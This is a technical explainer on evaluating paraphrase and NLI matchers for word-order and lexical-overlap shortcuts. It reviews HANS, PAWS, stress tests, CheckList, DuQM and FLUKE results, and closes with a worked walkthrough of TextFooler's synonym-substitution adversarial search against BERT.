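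HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and counted predictions of either "contradiction" or "neutral" as non-entailment. The accuracies below are percentages for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, in that order.

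| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Guessing would score 50% in every HANS column. BERT's few correct rejections came from particular templates. It rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

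The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Three linguists averaged 97%, but crowd workers got 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded more than half of the workers for failing control questions. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone can't explain why the models fail on only one kind.

Architecture doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the MNLI training data, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. A model that had only learned the templates would also score 100%, so they also tested short comparisons in which two animals, such as a cat and a dog, trade places. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed ones rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer comparisons it rose only from 26% to 33%.

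### How PAWS edits ordinary sentences

In paraphrase identification, models with the same weakness tend to accept any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases. QQP exposes little of this, because it has few pairs with identical words and most of those are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore made new pairs for PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) from sentences on Quora and Wikipedia.

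They began by swapping words. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags then serves as a template with slots. In "Flights from New York to Florida", two slots take a place name, and the only candidates are New York and Florida. The program fills the slots from left to right, using each word or phrase of the original once, while a language model scores the partial sentences and the program keeps the 100 best. From the finished sentences it takes the most probable one that differs from the original, $s'$, and accepts it if

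$$\log p(s') \geq \log p(s) - 3,$$

where $s$ is the original sentence and $p$ is the probability that the language model assigns. This keeps out swaps that read much worse than the original. Further rules removed nearly all swaps that only reorder a list, such as "A and B" becoming "B and A". In the end, only about 3% of the candidates were usable.

Swapping words usually changes the meaning. Human annotators labeled 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs as non-paraphrases. To get more true paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues used back-translation on the Wikipedia sentences. One system translated each sentence into German in five ways, and another translated each German version back into English in five ways, giving up to 25 rewordings. They kept the rewordings whose word-count vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original sentence's.

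They also wanted changes in word order, which they measured with the inversion rate. If $n$ words in one sentence have a counterpart in the other, they form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the inversion rate is the share of these pairs whose order is reversed. In their example, six words form 15 pairs, of which 9 are reversed, so the rate is $9/15 = 0.6$. At least half of the rewordings they selected had a rate above 0.02, a low threshold.

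Annotators then read each swapped sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. About 88% of the Quora sentences passed this review. Five annotators judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. One pair they dropped consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three annotators said the meanings differ and two said they don't. The difference is the same whichever century comes first, but a reader could also take the first century named as the one that needs explaining.

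The final step combined the two kinds of edit. If $s_1'$ is a paraphrase of $s_1$ and the swapped sentence $s_2$ is not, then $s_2$ and $s_1'$ can't be paraphrases of each other, so the pair went into the dataset without new labelling. If neither $s_1'$ nor $s_2$ means the same as $s_1$, they may or may not be paraphrases of each other, so Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out.

PAWS has 108,463 pairs. The Quora part has 12,665, of which 31.3% are paraphrases, and the main Wikipedia part has 65,401, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The remaining pairs are swapped Wikipedia sentences for extra training.

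### Why a test needs matching pairs too

A test for false matches needs matching pairs as well as non-matching ones. If all the pairs are non-matching, a matcher that always outputs "match" scores 0%, but one that always outputs "no match" scores 100%. If all the pairs match, the scores are reversed. With equal numbers of both, these two useless matchers each score 50%. HANS has equal numbers, and BERT's average over its six parts is about 55%, only slightly above the 50% it would get by accepting every pair.

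Matching and non-matching pairs also need a similar amount of word overlap. If the matching pairs shared fewer words, a model could pass by rejecting the pairs with the most overlap. *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification* (2024) reproduces three PAWS sentences that avoid this problem. The original is "The leaves are generally 1.5-4mm long and 0.2-0.7mm wide." One version changes "generally" to "usually" and gives the width before the length, so it matches. Another also uses "usually" but swaps the measurements, "0.2-0.7mm long and 1.5-4mm wide", so it doesn't match. Both versions share the same words with the original, so only a model that connects each measurement to its dimension can get both right.

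A simple way to check the balance is to train a model that uses little or no word order. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on counts of words and two-word sequences from the Wikipedia part of PAWS, and it reached 55.8% accuracy, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase".

The balance also matters within each type of sentence. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the HANS-style training data. BERT originally accepted all the valid inferences from passive sentences, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". After training in which the added passive examples were all non-entailments, it accepted none of them, probably because it had learned to reject passives in general.

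### What training on PAWS changes

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS, then repeated the test after adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | QQP (%) | PAWS, after training on QQP (%) | PAWS, after training on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and two-word counts | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
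| Decomposable Attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

In the Quora part of PAWS, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "match" would be right about 31% of the time. Before training on PAWS, BERT did hardly better. A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this, because BERT's ranking of the pairs was close to random. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases across all cut-offs, was 35.1%, while a random ranking would score about 31%.

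Training on PAWS raised that figure to 83.1% and left BERT's accuracy on QQP at 90.5%. For the weaker models, the gain in accuracy overstates what they learned. Always answering "no match" would score about 69% on these pairs, slightly more than either Decomposable Attention or ESIM reached. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it can't have learned which way a flight goes, and much of its improvement must come from predicting "no match" more often. Its ranking also improved, from 26.3% to 51.1%, which suggests that it found some other cue. A recurrent network that encodes each question separately, as an embedding model does, reached only 57.6% accuracy.

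The benefit of training on such pairs carries over only partly to other kinds of text. The neural matcher DIIN had a ranking score of 46.0% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS when trained only on QQP, 70.5% after training on the Quora part, and 92.9% after training on Wikipedia pairs. About 8% of the PAWS training pairs are identical sentences, because annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back into its source. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs because a model trained without them would give identical sentences low similarity scores.

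### PAWS in other languages

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators produced 23,659 pairs for evaluation, and the training data was machine-translated. A multilingual BERT trained on all seven languages scored 93.8% in English, 90.8% in French and 83.1% in Japanese. With only English training data, its accuracy in Japanese was 70.5%. These figures date from 2019, but they show why a model that does well in English should still be tested in the language it will be used in.

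Translation adds further difficulties. The translators worked on each sentence separately, so a name may appear in two forms within one pair, such as "Slovak" and "Slowake" in German. A model may then miss a match because of the name rather than the word order. Some labels are also wrong. The model failed in every language on 32 of the 2,000 test pairs, and some of those pairs contain errors carried over from PAWS. In one pair, the first sentence says that Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea, while the second says that Sarah married "Lea Thomas Wright Hill". The dataset labels this pair a match, although the swap moved the bride's surname to the groom.

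### Swapping subject and object in NLI

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) had already tried swaps on natural NLI sentences before HANS, in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*. They took SNLI premises with a subject, a verb and an object, and swapped the subject and object to make each hypothesis. Seven models trained on SNLI labeled between 85% and 99.7% of the 971 pairs as entailment. People who checked 100 of the pairs labeled 2% as entailment, 84% as contradiction and 14% as neutral.

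In a companion test, Nie and colleagues added an adjective to one noun in the premise and to a different noun in the hypothesis, which usually makes the pair neutral. ESIM got 4.8% of these pairs right. After training on subject-object swaps, it got 99.1% of the swaps right but only 6.5% of the adjective pairs, and it labeled many more of those pairs contradictions. It had apparently learned to handle swaps but little about word order in general. A tester who retrains a matcher on one kind of edit should therefore test it on another.

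Swaps can also introduce a new shortcut. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (Kim, Malon and Kadav, 2018) put hypotheses into the passive and then reversed the roles. "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", which still follows from the premise, and "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which doesn't. Three models trained on SNLI classified 81% to 84% of the ordinary passives correctly but only 1% to 5% of the reversed ones. After training on such examples, ESIM and a pretrained transformer scored over 98% on the reversed ones.

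Despite that apparent success, the models may have learned to spot nonsense, because the reversed sentences are often absurd. A classifier trained on the same data but shown only the hypothesis got 96% of them right. Kim and colleagues then swapped people's names in claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" sounds no stranger with the names reversed. The hypothesis-only classifier got 16% of these right. With training, ESIM rose from 3% to 62% and the transformer from 0% to 75%, though there were only 69 test pairs. Anyone who writes swapped pairs can run the same check by training a classifier on only one text from each pair.

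### Templates or edited sentences

A template determines the label of each pair it produces, and one program can write thousands of pairs in which only the chosen feature varies. If a matcher accepts every subject-object swap but rejects half of the invalid inferences from "if" clauses, the tester knows which construction to work on. But the sentences are stilted. Few people would write "The tourists by the actor called the authors", so a matcher's errors on it may never occur in use.

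Edited natural sentences cover more subjects and sound more like real input, but they take more work. Zhang and colleagues reported that each paraphrase judgment took about 24 seconds. At five judgments per pair, labelling the 61,615 swapped pairs that reached this stage would take roughly 2,050 hours. A team that only wants to test its own matcher needs far fewer pairs, but people still have to read them, because swapping words doesn't always change the meaning.

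It makes sense to use templates to find which constructions fail, then edit a few hundred sentences from the matcher's own domain to see whether the same failures occur there. A matcher that passes HANS and PAWS may still miss paraphrases that share few words, such as those in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*.

### Results on newer models

Language models newer than BERT can also do poorly on HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for two small language models from 2024. In the setting it labels "Prompt", Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.9% on entailed HANS pairs and 42.3% on non-entailed ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.5% and 43.4%. Both scored above 91% on MNLI. They rejected far more of the invalid HANS inferences than BERT did but still accepted more than half.

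*UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test and found the same weakness in BERT itself, which teams may still use because it is small. Among the non-entailed pairs, BERT models trained on MNLI in the ordinary way correctly classified 9.5% of the lexical overlap pairs, 1.4% of the subsequence pairs and 5.3% of the constituent pairs. These are averages over three training runs, and the lexical overlap score varied widely between them.

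*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) includes HANS in an evaluation of two 2025 models, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B, without letting them reason at length first. That restriction may matter, because extended reasoning helped a Claude model answer questions about sentences with nested clauses in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025). On the hard questions about complex but plausible sentences, it scored 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it. Those questions test whether a model can work out who did what to whom, but they don't require it to compare two texts.

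We found no PAWS scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so the PAWS figures above don't show how a current model would do. As with MNLI, newer models may have been trained on HANS and PAWS, so a high score on either would be more convincing if the model did equally well on new pairs made from the team's own texts.

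## Testing one linguistic ability at a time

HANS and PAWS both target one shortcut, lexical overlap. Matchers also make mistakes on negation, opposites, numbers and added details, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these causes the errors. A tester can identify the cause by sorting the test pairs by linguistic phenomenon and scoring each group separately.

### Stress tests built from a model's errors

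Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) chose which phenomena to test in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by reading 100 MNLI pairs that a strong model had misclassified. The model was a recurrent network from 2017 that encodes each sentence separately. Misleading word overlap explained 29% of the errors, negation words 13% and missing world knowledge 12%. Antonyms, numbers, unequal sentence lengths and bad grammar each explained 3% to 5%. Even people found 6% of the pairs unclear, and Naik and colleagues found no cause for 26%.

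They then generated thousands of test pairs in three groups. One group, the competence tests, requires knowledge of antonyms or numbers. For antonyms, a program replaced a word with its opposite from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and labelled the original and edited sentences a contradiction. For numbers, it built pairs from algebra problems. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails that he has less than 750 pounds. If the two sentences are swapped, the pair is neutral, because someone with less than 750 pounds doesn't necessarily have 350.

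The distraction tests add words that make no difference to the answer. If $T$ is a statement that is always true, adding it to the premise $p$ or the hypothesis $h$ changes nothing:

$$(p \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \land T \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \Rightarrow h \land T).$$

Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis in one test. In another, they added "and false is not true" to see whether the word "not" misleads the model. In a third, they added "and true is true" to the premise five times to make the premise and hypothesis unequal in length. For the noise test, they misspelled one word of the hypothesis.

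Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the tests on the large versions of three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The table shows their accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 33.

| Test | Recurrent network (2017) | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, unchanged | 74.2 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
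| Antonyms | 15.1 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 74.7 |
| Numbers | 21.2 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| "and true is true" in the hypothesis | 47.2 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 71.0 |
| "and false is not true" in the hypothesis | 39.5 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| "and true is true" five times in the premise | 48.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 | 87.2 |
| Misspelled word | 51.1 | 79.5 | 85.3 | 83.5 |

The recurrent network did worse than guessing on antonyms. The two sentences in an antonym pair share nearly all their words, and the models of that time usually labeled such pairs as entailments. The pretrained models did much better on antonyms, and misspellings and long premises barely lowered their scores. The phrase with "not" still lowered each pretrained model's score by about 30 points.

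The word "not" may not have caused this loss. Naik and colleagues found that the extra errors were wrong predictions of "neutral", whereas models misled by "not" should have predicted "contradiction" more often. They suspected the loss of word overlap instead, since the added words have no counterpart in the premise. But Aspillaga and colleagues found that adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by 18 points, while repeating the phrase up to five times brought it almost back to normal. This recovery doesn't fit the overlap explanation, because the repetitions reduced overlap further.

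Models with similar scores can also make opposite errors. With the "not" phrase added, BERT and XLNet mostly mislabeled entailments as neutral, while RoBERTa mostly mislabeled neutral pairs as entailments. In a fact-checking system, RoBERTa would mark unsupported claims as supported, and the other two would miss supported ones. A tester should therefore record which wrong answer the model gives in each category, as well as how often it is wrong.

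Some of the labels are doubtful too. When three people checked 100 of the antonym pairs, at least two of them confirmed the contradiction in only 86. XLNet's score of 74.7% may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

### Replacing a single word

People don't normally end a sentence with "and false is not true", so a failure on such a sentence may never matter in use. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) used more ordinary sentences in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from the SNLI training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. In one pair, the premise describes a man holding a saxophone and the hypothesis describes him holding an electric guitar. The new words all occur in the training data. Three crowd workers judged each pair, and Glockner and colleagues dropped the pair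 if even one worker found the new sentence incorrect.

The resulting 8,193 pairs are easier for people than SNLI, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. Model accuracy fell, from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% for ESIM and from 84.7% to 51.9% for Decomposable Attention. These accuracies are hard to interpret because 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten both models.

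The scores for each kind of word are more useful. ESIM got 96.1% of changed colors right, 75.5% of changed numbers, 25.4% of changed countries and 3.3% of changed planets, though there were only 60 pairs with planets. It also got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but this doesn't show that it can recognize synonyms, because a model that labels any two nearly identical sentences as entailment would do just as well.

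Glockner and colleagues found a likely reason for the differences by counting, for each word pair, how many contradictions in the training data had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% for pairs with no such examples, 70.6% for pairs with one to four and 98.5% for pairs with 100 or more. It had apparently learned many individual word pairs, but not the general idea that some terms exclude each other. A tester with access to the training data can make the same count and report results separately for word pairs the model has never seen.

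Decomposable Attention had a further problem because it uses pretrained word vectors and keeps them fixed. Words that occur in similar sentences, such as the names of two countries, have similar vectors. The model's accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% for the least similar word pairs to 20.2% for the most similar.

### Three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that divides tests by what the tester expects to happen. A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple, labelled examples of one behavior, similar to a unit test in software. For QQP, it could consist entirely of non-matching question pairs, such as "What fruit is low in fat?" and "What fruit is high in fat?"

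In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not change the label, such as adding a typing error, and expects the prediction to stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester expects the prediction to change in a particular way. For example, if a matcher accepts two questions about hotels in Paris, changing "Paris" to "Rome" in one of them should make it reject the pair, or at least become less confident that the questions match.

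Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, because the tester only compares the predictions before and after the edit. A team can run them on thousands of pairs from its own logs. The team needs both kinds of test, because a matcher that predicts a match for every pair passes every invariance test.

### Building a suite from real search questions

*DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a test suite for Chinese question matching, built from questions that people had typed into the search engine Baidu. Its 10,121 pairs cover 32 kinds of edit, including single-word changes, changes in word order, misspellings and added filler words.

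A program first marked the parts of speech, names and grammatical structure of each question and estimated which words were most important. It then replaced one of those words or inserted a new one. Zhu and colleagues found replacements by searching for words with similar characters or meanings and looking up synonyms and antonyms. For insertions, they used a language model that suggests a word for a gap, along with lists of negation and time words. They took most of the swaps unedited from the log, by searching for questions that differed by a few characters and using the grammatical structure to find pairs in which two words had changed places.

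They kept an edited question only if it also appeared in the search log, so a real user had once typed exactly those words. This rules out sentences like those with "and true is true". It probably also favors short, common questions, since long ones rarely recur word for word.

Linguists at Baidu then reviewed the 10,167 remaining pairs. They removed 20 for bad language and 26 that fitted no category, and moved 972 to a different category. Three of them labelled each pair, and the majority decided the label. A senior linguist rechecked a tenth of the labels, and the annotators had to redo the work if more than 5% of those were wrong. They relabelled 185 pairs, or 1.8%.

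Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, and argue that this is unnecessary with experts. The agreement rate would have been useful, because some labels are debatable. For example, the suite treats "why burp" and "why always burp" as different questions, but a search engine could reasonably show the same page for both.

### Reading the results as a diagnosis

Zhu and colleagues trained six models on LCQMC, a dataset with about 239,000 training pairs from Baidu's question-and-answer site. The models' accuracies on the LCQMC test set were all between 87.1% and 87.7%. On DuQM they ranged from 66.6% for BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, to 73.8% for the two largest models. These totals are of limited use because 72.3% of DuQM's pairs don't match, so always answering "no match" would have beaten four of the six models.

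The separate categories show much more, especially when one kind of edit has both a harmless and a harmful version. "Can I eat fish with egg" still asks the same thing after "fish" and "egg" change places, but a question about flights from Beijing to Shanghai doesn't survive such a swap. BERT-base got 97.3% of the harmless swaps right and only 14.5% of the harmful ones. Since the correct answer to a harmful swap is "no match", it must have accepted the other 85.5%. The difference between the two acceptance rates is

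$$d = 97.3 - (100 - 14.5) = 11.8 \text{ points}.$$

A matcher that always recognised whether a swap matters would have $d = 100$, and one whose answers were unrelated to the swap's effect would have $d = 0$. BERT-base had a $d$ close to 0, so it seems to have answered "match" almost regardless of what the swap did.

The same calculation works for other edits in DuQM. The table gives the share of pairs that BERT-base accepted. It also gives $d$ for RoBERTa-large.

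| Edit | Accepted when the meaning stays (%) | Accepted when it changes (%) | $d$, BERT-base | $d$, RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words swapped | 97.3 | 85.5 | 11.8 | 45.3 |
| Noun replaced | 51.1 | 13.4 | 37.7 | 52.7 |
| Verb replaced | 80.0 | 28.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| Adjective replaced | 75.7 | 25.7 | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| Adverb replaced | 98.7 | 80.9 | 17.8 | 59.0 |
| Filler word or adverb added | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

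In the last row, the harmless edits are mostly small words like "so", as in "so why people dream", and the harmful ones are inserted adverbs. The comparison is rough because the two halves of each row come from different questions and DuQM has only 26 pairs with synonymous adverbs.

BERT-base rejected almost half of the pairs in which a synonym had replaced a noun, such as two names for the kiwifruit, so it evidently doesn't accept every pair. It tended to reject pairs with different nouns even when the meaning was the same, and to accept pairs in which word order or an adverb changed the meaning. A team that only lowered the cut-off to catch more synonyms would therefore also accept even more pairs that describe flights in opposite directions.

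RoBERTa-large was more accurate in every row, but only barely when words were added. Across all six models, the highest accuracy on inserted adverbs was 5.8%. On inserted adjectives, as in "what are types of apps" and "what are types of mobile apps", BERT-base scored 23.5% and MacBERT-large only 10.4%. But accuracy on antonyms rose from 50.6% for BERT-base to over 90% for both large models. A bigger model may therefore fix some weaknesses but not others. Before attributing the errors on inserted words to the model, a tester should check the labels of such pairs in the training data, since annotators may have accepted "why burp" and "why always burp" as duplicates.

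BERT-base got a high score, 83.2%, on pairs of questions with different numbers, such as a blood pressure of 130/100 in one and 120/100 in the other. But none of these pairs match, so the score doesn't show whether BERT-base would accept "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as a match.

DuQM includes negation pairs that match in meaning. BERT-base correctly rejected 69.9% of pairs like "why baby cries" and "why baby doesn't cry". But it accepted only 29.9% of pairs in which a negation and an opposite cancelled out, such as "too excited" and "can't calm down". The smaller version of MacBERT scored 93.3% and 31.1% on the same two categories. Both models may be treating a negation word as a sign that the questions differ, but the second category has only 59 pairs.

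Misspellings caused more trouble in DuQM than in the English stress tests. All six models wrongly rejected at least about a third of the misspelled pairs, and the large models did slightly worse than BERT-base. A mistyped English word is usually still recognisable, but the wrong character in DuQM is a common Chinese character, so the model may read a different word.

### Artificial examples and natural questions

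Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial examples helps with natural questions. They retrained RoBERTa-large after adding examples from either PWWS or TextFooler, two programs that replace words with synonyms until a model makes a mistake. They then tested it on new examples from both programs, first using unreviewed examples and then only those that their annotators had reviewed and found natural. The table shows accuracy in percent.

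| Test set | Trained on LCQMC only | With PWWS examples | With TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, unreviewed | 58.1 | 97.6 | 78.5 |
| PWWS, natural | 81.5 | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| TextFooler, unreviewed | 57.1 | 73.1 | 80.8 |
| TextFooler, natural | 87.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| CheckList pairs, translated | 76.9 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| DuQM | 73.8 | 75.2 | 71.4 |

Training on PWWS examples raised accuracy by 39.5 points on unreviewed PWWS examples but by only 0.3 points on natural ones. Training on TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on natural TextFooler examples by 5.8 points. Each of these natural sets has 200 pairs, so that drop is only about 12 pairs, but neither result shows a large gain on natural examples.

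One possible explanation is that the programs gave every edited training pair its original label, even if a bad synonym had changed the meaning. The model could then score well on the unreviewed test sets by learning to ignore such changes, which would not help it with natural questions. The first column fits this explanation, since the model did far better on the natural examples than on the unreviewed ones before any extra training.

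The result on DuQM is weaker evidence because most of its pairs contain a harmful edit, which synonym replacement isn't meant to teach a model about. The experiment also covers only one model and two programs. Still, a team that retrains on artificial examples should measure the benefit on natural ones.

### Language models

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of testing to prompted language models. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of small edit to existing test data. Crowd workers rejected edits that were wrong or not fluent, which was necessary because GPT-4o got only about half of some kinds of edit right, and 73% of the negations. Other workers labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels.

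None of the six tasks is paraphrase identification or NLI. The closest is detecting whether the last turn in a conversation contradicts an earlier one, which is much like NLI with the conversation as the premise. Otmakhova and colleagues measured how often an edit changed whether the model was correct:

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the model is right about the original item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited item. Suppose that out of 100 items, 20 go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 10 points, but $U$ is 30. A high $U$ therefore means unstable answers, which isn't the same as a large loss of accuracy.

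Negation had the largest effect on all eight models in the contradiction task. $U$ was 29% for BERT, 31% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama 3.1 and 25% for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, two models that reason before they answer. Each kind of edit had about 100 items, so these differences are too small to rank the models. Swapping two people or things, such as changing "Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob", gave a $U$ of 16.2% for GPT-5 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. Misspellings gave a $U$ of only 1% for GPT-5.

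GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a setting that lets their answers vary between runs, so some of the changes could be due to chance. But GPT-5's result for misspellings was 1%, so chance probably explains little of its result on negation. Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit to expect didn't consistently help. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its successors may do better.

### Choosing categories from a system's own traffic

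The right categories depend on the task, so a team that copies its tests from another task could easily miss its model's main weakness. In *FLUKE*, negation had an average $U$ of 30% for detecting contradictions but only 7.4% for finding names in a text. For finding names, the largest effect, at 25.8%, came from replacing names and cultural terms with ones from less represented regions.

Before choosing categories, the team has to decide which differences matter to its users. A medical site must separate questions about two different blood pressure readings, but its team may decide to treat "why burp" and "why always burp" as the same question. In that case, the burping pair belongs in the suite as a match.

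The team can then read a hundred or so of the matcher's real errors, as Naik and colleagues did, and note what kind of difference caused each one. If nobody has labelled any errors yet, the team can search the logs for questions that differ by only a few characters, as Zhu and colleagues did for their swaps. This finds the small differences that occur in real use, which may be dates and directions in a travel service, or model numbers and sizes in a shop.

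Each category needs enough matching and non-matching pairs. If a matcher gets a share $p$ of $n$ pairs right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 pairs and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points, so the true accuracy probably lies between about 72% and 88%. DuQM has only 22 pairs for changed measure words, as in "a bunch of flowers" and "a flower". BERT-base scored 30.3% on them, with a margin of error of about 19 points in either direction.

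If the team also wants a total, it should weight the categories by how often they occur in its traffic:

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the accuracy in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share of the traffic. The weights can matter more than the choice of model. With nine changed numbers for every inserted adverb, BERT-base would score about 75% on such pairs. With nine inserted adverbs for every changed number, it would score about 12%.

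Frequency shouldn't be the only basis for choosing test categories, because a rare error can be the most harmful one. A fact-checking team would keep a category for "increased" and "reduced" even if such pairs were rare. Reading through a model's errors also won't reveal every category worth testing, since Naik and colleagues could find no cause for a quarter of the errors they read.

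## Searching for adversarial examples automatically

A program can search for weaknesses that nobody suspects, which testers can't write tests for. It can edit a pair of texts in hundreds of ways, submit each version to the matcher and keep the ones that the matcher gets wrong. PWWS and TextFooler, which generated the examples Zhu and colleagues used for retraining, both work this way.

### The four choices in a search

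*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a search by four choices. The goal defines what counts as success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The permitted edits are the kinds of change the program can make, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The constraints reject edits that seem to change the meaning or break the grammar. The search method determines which edits the program tries, and in what order.

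The order matters because nobody can try everything. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, the number of edited versions is

$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

For an eight-word hypothesis with ten replacements per word, that is more than 214 million. The program therefore needs a sign that it is getting closer, and it usually takes

$$\text{score}(x') = 1 - p_y(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the edited input and $p_y$ is the probability that the matcher gives to $y$, the correct label of the original. This treats $y$ as still correct after the edit, which the program has no way of checking. If the constraints let through an edit that changes the meaning, the search will count a correct answer as a failure.

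### TextFooler on one pair

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the matcher's label probabilities. In one of the paper's SNLI pairs, the premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach". The pair is neutral, since a child can hold a beach ball anywhere. TextFooler edits the hypothesis. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, but the final sentence is TextFooler's actual output.

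TextFooler begins by deleting each word in turn to see how much the matcher depends on it:

$$I(w) = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus w}),$$

where $x_{\setminus w}$ is the input without the word $w$. Suppose BERT gives "neutral" a probability of 0.80, which falls to 0.50 without "beach" and to 0.70 without "child". The importance of "beach" is then 0.30 and that of "child" 0.10. When a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability. It leaves common words such as "the", "is" and "at" alone.

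To replace "beach", TextFooler uses word vectors designed to bring synonyms together and takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for "beach". It keeps only the nouns and puts each one into the sentence, then discards any new sentence that a separate sentence encoder rates as too different from the old one. The matcher labels the remaining sentences. If it gets any of them wrong, TextFooler returns the mislabelled sentence most similar to the original and stops.

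Suppose no candidate changes BERT's prediction, but "shore" lowers the probability of "neutral" the most, to 0.55. TextFooler keeps "shore" and moves on to "child". Replacing "child" with "youngster" changes BERT's prediction to "entailment", so the search ends with "The youngster is at the shore".

The filters can let ungrammatical sentences through. In another pair, TextFooler changed "The boys are in band uniforms" to "The boys are in band garment", which passed the part-of-speech filter because "uniforms" and "garment" are both nouns.

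Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test pairs per dataset. The MNLI columns cover genres that also occur in the training data.

| Model | SNLI, before (%) | SNLI, after (%) | Queries per pair | MNLI, before (%) | MNLI, after (%) | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.3 | 3.5 | 57 | 70.9 | 6.7 | 70 |
| ESIM | 86.5 | 5.1 | 58 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 72 |
| BERT | 89.4 | 4.0 | 60 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 78 |

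TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, an attack success rate of $(89.4 - 4.0)/89.4 \approx 95.5\%$. It changed 18.5% of the words in hypotheses that average eight words, so changing one or two words was usually enough.

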